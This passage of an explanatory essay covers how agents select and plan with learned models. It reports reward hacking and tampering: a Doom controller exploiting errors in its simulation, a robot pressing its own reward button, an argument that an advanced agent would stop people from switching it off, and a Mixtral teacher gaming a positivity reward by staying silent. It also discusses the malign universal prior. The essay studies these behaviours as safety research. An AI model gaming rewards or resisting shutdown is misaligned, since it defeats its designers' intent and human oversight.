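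A time limit can also increase the amount of structure a model needs. To predict the moves of a perfect chess player, an observer with unlimited time needs only the rules and an instruction to search every continuation. An observer with a second per move must know a lot about openings, threats and endgames. Finzi and colleagues conclude that a model trained to predict may have to contain more structure than the process that generated its data. They estimate the amount of structure from training runs, essentially by adding up how far the code lengths during training exceed those at the end. On pure noise the code length never falls, and on constant data it falls at once, so both give estimates close to zero. They report that the estimates track how well models do on later tasks.

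The same reasoning could apply to the orbits. Using the law of force to predict a planet's position far in the future takes many small steps, while an ellipse gives the position almost directly. The ellipse may be the better model for a network that can do only a fixed amount of calculation per forecast, even if it is useless for calculating forces.

A large amount of structure is not evidence that a model is true or causal, since the ellipses and the chess player's rules of thumb count towards it as much as a law of nature would. The best model can also change with the time limit. In the rain example, "follow the majority of instruments 1 to 101" takes a few dozen bits to state and is almost never wrong, but only an observer with time to read 101 instruments every morning can use it.

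## When an agent plans with the model it selected

The weather forecaster who trusts a lucky instrument learns of each mistake the next day, but an agent that uses its model to choose between actions may never learn of its mistakes. Even AIXI's forecasts are guaranteed to become accurate only *on policy*, as Leike and Hutter put it, meaning for the actions it actually takes. It has no *off-policy* guarantee, which would also cover the actions it never tries.

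### Actions the agent never tries

The dogmatic prior is an extreme case of this, but an agent with reasonable beliefs can get stuck too. Suppose a left button always gives a reward of 0.5, and the agent thinks there is a 95% chance that the right button always gives 0.2 and a 5% chance that it always gives 1. Pressing right once would show which is true. That press gives 0.24 on average, which is 0.26 less than pressing left, but it also brings a 5% chance of getting 0.5 more at every later step. With a discount factor of 0.9, meaning each step counts nine-tenths as much as the one before, that chance is worth 0.05 × 0.5 × 9 = 0.225. This is less than 0.26, so the agent never presses right. If the right button does give 1, the agent remains 95% sure of a falsehood while predicting all of its own rewards perfectly. A more patient agent, with a discount factor above about 0.91, would try the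 right button.

Leike and Hutter mention two repairs, extra exploration and *optimism*, which means acting as if a favourable model were true until the evidence rules it out. In a third, *Thompson sampling*, the agent picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by its current beliefs, and follows the best policy for that hypothesis for a while. Aslanides tried this on a grid of 100 tiles with one hidden dispenser of rewards. In 50 runs, the agent never found the dispenser within the first 50 steps. It was much slower than an approximation of AIXI because it kept committing to unproductive policies.

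Aslanides also tested an agent that plans with a single model, the simplest one its observations haven't ruled out. On a grid where a model counted as simpler if it put the reward dispenser closer to the start, this agent checked the tiles one after another. That worked well when the dispenser was near the start and always gave a reward, but it failed when the dispenser gave rewards only some of the time. If a dispenser gives a reward on three visits in four, ten visits without one have a probability of about one in a million. They still don't strictly rule out the model that puts the dispenser there, so the agent stays. An agent that weighted all the models by their probability would have moved on much earlier.

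### Searching for good plans finds the model's errors

Planning makes a model's errors more harmful because the agent picks the plan that the model rates highest. Suppose one familiar plan is worth 2, and the model rates it correctly. All unfamiliar plans are worth 0, but the model's estimates of them have random errors with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the agent compares ten unfamiliar plans with the familiar one, there is a 21% chance that at least one looks better. With a thousand, this is practically certain, and the best of them will look as if it were worth about 3.2, so a more thorough search leads to a worse choice.

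A short code length gives little protection against model errors that mislead a planner. Suppose a situation comes up once in a million steps of the training data, and the model assigns only a 1% probability to what always happens next. The error adds 6.6 bits to the code length per million steps, which hardly affects the total. But if the model wrongly predicts a large reward in that situation, a planner will try to reach it.

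In *World Models* (2018), Ha and Schmidhuber saw this happen in a level of the game Doom where monsters throw fireballs at the player. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100 (about a minute). They recorded 10,000 games of random play and trained two networks on them. One compresses each picture to 64 numbers. The other predicts a probability distribution for the next picture's 64 numbers and whether the player dies, so it can stand in for the game. A controller with 1,088 parameters then learned to play entirely inside this simulation.

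In early experiments, the controller found ways of moving that kept the simulated monsters from shooting. If a fireball began to form, the controller could extinguish it by moving in a certain way. Neither trick works in the real game. The controller could also read the predicting network's internal state, which Ha and Schmidhuber compare to giving a player access to the game engine's memory.

They made the tricks harder to find by adding randomness to the simulation, controlled by a setting called the *temperature*. The table gives average survival times. In the real game, an agent that moves at random survives for 210 steps, and the best entry on the public leaderboard at the time survived for 820.

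| Temperature | Score in the simulation | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

At the two lowest temperatures, the controller is almost perfect in the simulation and slightly worse than random in the game. At 0.10 it needs no trick to score well in the simulation, which stays so close to its most probable outcomes that the monsters never shoot. At 1.15 the controller beats the leaderboard, although its scores still vary a great deal from game to game. The simulated score falls with every increase in temperature, so it can't be used to choose the best setting. Ha and Schmidhuber found that setting by testing controllers in the real game.

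They add that models which estimate their own uncertainty reduce the problem but don't solve it. For harder tasks, they propose a loop in which the controller plays the real game, the model learns from the new recordings, and the controller trains on the improved model. A controller that tries to extinguish a fireball in the real game produces the data the model lacked. This works in a game, where dying only ends a round, but it is a poor way to discover that a plan for a power station relied on an error in the model. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), which retells the Doom case, notes that learned simulations can run faster than many conventional ones, so developers have a reason to keep using them.

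### Two explanations of the same rewards

A model can also predict every reward correctly and still lead an agent to do something its designers didn't want. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, consider an agent that has to learn from its rewards what pleases its designers. The agent may conclude that the sending of the reward itself pleased them.

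Suppose an office manager presses a button whenever a robot has tidied a room, and the button sends a reward of 1 to the robot's computer. In one model, the reward comes from tidy rooms, and in another it comes from the signal.

| Situation | Forecast of the tidy-room model | Forecast of the signal model | Reward received |
|---|---|---|---|
| The room is tidy and the manager presses | 1 | 1 | 1 |
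| The room is untidy and nobody presses | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The room is untidy and the robot presses | 0 | 1 | 1 |

A million days of ordinary tidying can't distinguish the two models, because the data contain only the first two situations. Observing the third would immediately refute the tidy-room model, but no observation can refute the signal model, because every reward reaches the robot as a signal.

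The robot may have good reason to run the test. Suppose it is 90% sure of the tidy-room model and gets an average reward of 0.5 per step from tidying. Pressing the button once gives 0.1 on average, a loss of 0.4. If the signal model is true, the robot gains an extra 0.5 at every later step, and a 10% chance of that is an average gain of 0.05 per step. The test therefore raises the robot's expected total reward if more than eight steps remain afterward. Exploration would have helped the agent with the untried right button, but here it leads the robot to press the button that the designers wanted it to leave alone.

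Aslanides simulated a simple case of this, in which one tile of the grid changes the agent's perceptions. The agent looked for the reward dispenser until that tile came within its planning range of six steps, then went straight to the tile instead. From then on every observation carried the maximum reward, and the agent did nothing useful. As with the delusion box, the agent could foresee the effect, so the experiment doesn't show that an agent would discover such a tile on its own.

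Cohen and Hutter conclude in The Decoder that deploying a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind would probably be incompatible with humanity's survival. To keep its reward at the maximum, the agent would have to stop anyone who might switch it off or take back the button. The argument depends on six assumptions.

| Assumption | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| The agent is at least as good as people at forming hypotheses about its environment | A narrow system might never consider the signal model |
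| It weighs the costs and benefits of learning and acts accordingly | A system might follow habits from training and never run the test |
| It has no strong initial bias towards the intended explanation | The intended model might have a much shorter description |
| The test is cheap | Supervisors might notice the first attempt and retrain the system |
| With enough possible actions, lasting control of the reward is achievable | The system might have very few actions available |
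| The agent can outplay people who try to stop it | People might retain a decisive advantage |

The third assumption matters most for compression. If the tidy-room model were 30 bits shorter, the robot would favour it by a billion to one, and pressing the button would be worthwhile only over about a billion steps. But any complete model of the office must include the button and the wire, because the robot's observations depend on them. Adding "reward is whatever arrives on the wire" lengthens that model very little, whereas defining "tidy" may take a long description. Towards AI's *Can Reinforcement Learning Agents Learn to Game The System?* accepts that the assumption about possible actions fails for a system that can do only a few things, but suggests that internet access would make many more possible.

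Another objection, discussed in Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, is that training with rewards need not produce an agent that wants reward. For example, a monk may correctly predict that a drug would feel better than any meditation and still refuse it, because taking it would change what the monk cares about. Cohen has replied that if an agent judges its success by the rewards it receives and pursues success, it will behave as the argument predicts, whether it ultimately cares about reward or just enjoys winning. This answers the objection for agents that judge success this way, but whether training produces them is an empirical question that the argument doesn't settle.

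Hibbard's model-based utility would avoid the ambiguity if the designers could specify "tidy" before seeing the robot's model. Cohen and colleagues examine several other remedies, including agents that care only about the near future and agents that imitate people, and have concerns about each. An imitator has no reward to seize, so its safety depends on how well it predicts what a person would do.

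### Reasoners inside the universal prior

Even Solomonoff's ideal predictor may be unsafe to rely on. In 2016 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued that some short programs in the universal prior contain intelligent beings who predict accurately in order to influence whoever uses the prediction. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* explains the argument in more detail.

Suppose the task is to predict what a person will type next. One program could simulate the person and the room. Another could simulate the whole universe from its beginning and then locate the keyboard. The second program may well be shorter, because simple laws and a simple starting state take fewer bits than a detailed description of a room, and Solomonoff's prior ignores running time. A third program could simulate a different universe with even simpler laws and read its predictions from some location in that universe.

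If intelligent life evolves in that other universe and spreads, it may gain control of the location the program reads. Its scientists could notice that their laws of physics are simple and conclude that their universe has a noticeable weight in other people's universal priors. They could then simulate universes like ours, look for someone about to make an important decision using the prior, and copy that person's data into the location the program reads. The program would predict correctly until the decision, then predict whatever served the purposes of the other universe's inhabitants.

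The essay estimates how short such a program could be, using the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a few rules. Programmers have written the game in as few as six bytes. The essay allows another eight bytes for a starting pattern from which life might evolve and two for a rule that says which cell to read and how often, for a total of 16. It gives 10 to 1,000 bytes as a reasonable range. By comparison, it estimates that singling out an important decision in our world takes at least a million bytes of information.

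Those figures don't settle the matter, because 16 bytes are enough to specify a universe with life in it but not one person's typing. The program has to compete with honest programs that predict the same data. It can save bits by letting its inhabitants choose which data to predict. According to the essay, perhaps one universe in a million to a billion uses a reference machine that favours them, and one decision in a thousand is important. Concentrating on those cases saves 30 to 40 bits.

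An honest program could save the same number of bits by including a direct instruction to look for important decisions. In an online debate with Christiano, a critic estimated how many bits each approach would need.

| Part of the program | Bits |
|---|---|
| Intelligent life appears | 18 |
| The output hasn't begun before it appears | 18 |
| The inhabitants guess correctly where the program reads | 40 |
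| They decide to copy important data from other universes | 15 |
| They decide to mislead the user at the right moment | 5 |
| Total for the manipulators | 96 |
| A direct instruction to look for important decisions | 30 |

On these numbers, the honest program has 2^66 times the weight, and the manipulators hardly matter. Christiano answered that a program could search for any pattern that a civilisation had plainly built as a signal, so the inhabitants wouldn't have to guess so precisely. The critic then lowered the 40 bits to 25, which still leaves a gap of 51 bits. But the critic's original range for that item was 18 to 150 bits, so the estimates don't settle the question.

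Several objections have good replies. A program that predicts correctly and then starts to mislead need not be longer than one that only predicts correctly, because the change of behaviour follows from the inhabitants' plans and doesn't have to be written into the program. The influences of different civilisations might also cancel out, but the essay replies that very few civilisations may be both simple enough to matter and interested in the same decision. A more serious objection is that simulating our history precisely enough could take more resources than the inhabitants would gain, which the essay treats as an open empirical question. *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument* raises a related doubt, that the inhabitants would have to understand the prior well enough to control it with much less computing power than it takes to use it. A reply in the same discussion is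 that such gaps are common, since algorithms for the same problem differ enormously in efficiency.

Solomonoff's error bound still applies, so manipulators can't mislead a predictor forever. Their program loses most of its weight each time it makes a confident false forecast. The bound limits the number and size of the errors but not which decisions they affect, and the manipulators might need only one wrong forecast to get the decision they want.

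The argument doesn't carry over directly to practical systems. Nobody can run Solomonoff's predictor, and if nobody relies on it, the inhabitants have nothing to gain. A penalty on running time also greatly reduces the weight of programs that simulate billions of years of history. A language model does far too little calculation per token to simulate another civilisation. But the argument does undermine the assumption that a better approximation to the universal prior must be safer.

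### When unwanted behaviour is cheap

Language models raise a more practical version of this problem. Developers who train a base model further to earn rewards often add a penalty on its KL divergence from the original. The penalty is meant to keep it close to what people would write. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) shows that the best policy under such a penalty gives an output x the probability

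π(x) = π₀(x) · e^(r(x)) / Z,

where π₀ is the base model, r the reward in units set by the strength of the penalty, and Z a constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. An output that the base model considers 22,000 times less likely than another becomes equally likely if its reward is 10 units higher. An output with a probability of zero stays at zero.

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) point out in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that a cautious predictor rarely gives anything a probability of zero. Suppose a person never deletes files without asking, and an imitator that has watched for a while still gives a 1% chance to deleting them without asking. The imitator's code for the person's behaviour is only 0.014 bits per action longer than the optimal code. An agent that deletes files without asking 1% of the time has a KL divergence of zero from the imitator, but an infinite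 one from the person. Keeping an agent close to a good imitator therefore doesn't guarantee that it will act like the person.

Their main theorem concerns an imitator that uses Solomonoff's prior. Any hypothesis about how the person behaves can be altered by adding the instruction "once event E has happened, switch to a policy that earns nearly the maximum reward". The addition has to describe the event, the reward and a target for the search, and it also needs a fixed amount of code. If it takes 100 bits in total, the altered hypothesis has 2^(−100) of the original's weight. Until E happens, both hypotheses predict the same actions, so the odds between them stay the same, as they do between an environment and its twin under the dogmatic prior.

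When E does happen, the imitator still gives the reward-seeking policy a probability of roughly 2^(−100), so adopting it incurs a total penalty of about 100 bits, or 0.0001 bits per step over the next million steps. This is true however carefully the person behaved. If the agent can keep its reward at the maximum only by taking control of it, the penalty doesn't prevent that unless the total allowed over the agent's whole lifetime is small.

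More training data hardly helps. E has to be an event that hasn't happened before, and more data eliminates some of the simplest candidates. But Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that hasn't yet happened grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They see a practical parallel in self-driving cars, which keep encountering road conditions that are absent from enormous datasets.

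Replacing KL divergence with another measure can make things worse. *Total variation distance* is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to the same set of outcomes. Under a limit on this distance, the agent can shift probability solely to reward-maximising actions, even if the base policy is the trusted person rather than an imitation.

#### A teacher that says nothing

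Cohen and colleagues looked for the same pattern in Mixtral, an open language model. They trained one copy by reinforcement learning to play a teacher, while an unaltered copy played the student. A second model scored the positivity of each student reply from 0 to 1, and this score was the teacher's reward. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens. The teacher had a fixed budget of either 14 or 29 bits (10 or 20 in natural logarithms) for its KL divergence from the base model over the whole conversation, instead of the usual penalty per token.

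With the larger budget, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then tended to say nothing too, and each empty reply counted as neutral, which earned 0.5. The teacher also switched from double to single line spacing, which fitted more empty replies into the conversation. With the smaller budget, the teacher tried the same approach but couldn't always get the student to stay silent.

Staying silent adds little to the agent's total divergence from the base model, because the base model gives silence a higher probability once it has occurred. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the first silent turn has a probability of 1 in 1,000, the second 1 in 4, and every later one 90%. Forty silent turns then add about 18 bits, compared with 400 if each were as improbable as the first. The real teachers showed the same pattern, using most of their divergence budget in the first few turns. Longer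 conversations with the same total budget had a lower divergence per token, but silence was as frequent as in shorter ones under the smaller budget and more frequent under the larger. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to look at the total divergence rather than the average per token.

The smaller budget would allow behaviour that the base model predicts in about 1 in 22,000 conversations. They doubt that even 1 in 22,000 real teachers would keep answering a remark such as "I didn't want to bother you" with silence. If they are right, the trained teacher is further from human behaviour than its distance from the base model suggests. When GPT-3.5 compared pairs of conversations, it preferred the untrained teacher to the one with the smaller budget 85% of the time, and to the one with the larger budget 89% of the time.

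The experiment is small, with three successful training runs for each budget and a base model that is now old. The teacher's worst behavior was rudeness. The results support the claim that an agent can exploit a predictor's tendency to continue simple patterns, but they don't test whether the policies with the highest reward are themselves simple, because silence has a short description whatever the reward is.

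#### Asking for help instead of guessing

Cohen and colleagues propose a more pessimistic imitator. It keeps a set of still-plausible hypotheses about the person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If three hypotheses give deleting the files a chance of 5%, 1% and zero, the imitator gives it zero. The probabilities may then sum to less than 1, and the imitator asks a person for help with the remaining probability. If the set includes the true description of the person, an agent with a given budget stays at least as close to the person as if the penalty had used the person's real behaviour. The designers can make this condition as likely to hold as they want by keeping more hypotheses.

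The agent asks for help less often over time, since the cubes of the probabilities that it asks have a finite sum. But the method requires far too much computation, and nobody has a practical approximation with the same guarantee. Several trained models might serve as the set of hypotheses, though Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to recommend this where a mistake could be catastrophic, because all the models might omit the same possibility. The method would also limit a system that could do better than people, since an unusually good plan may differ from human behaviour as much as a harmful one does.
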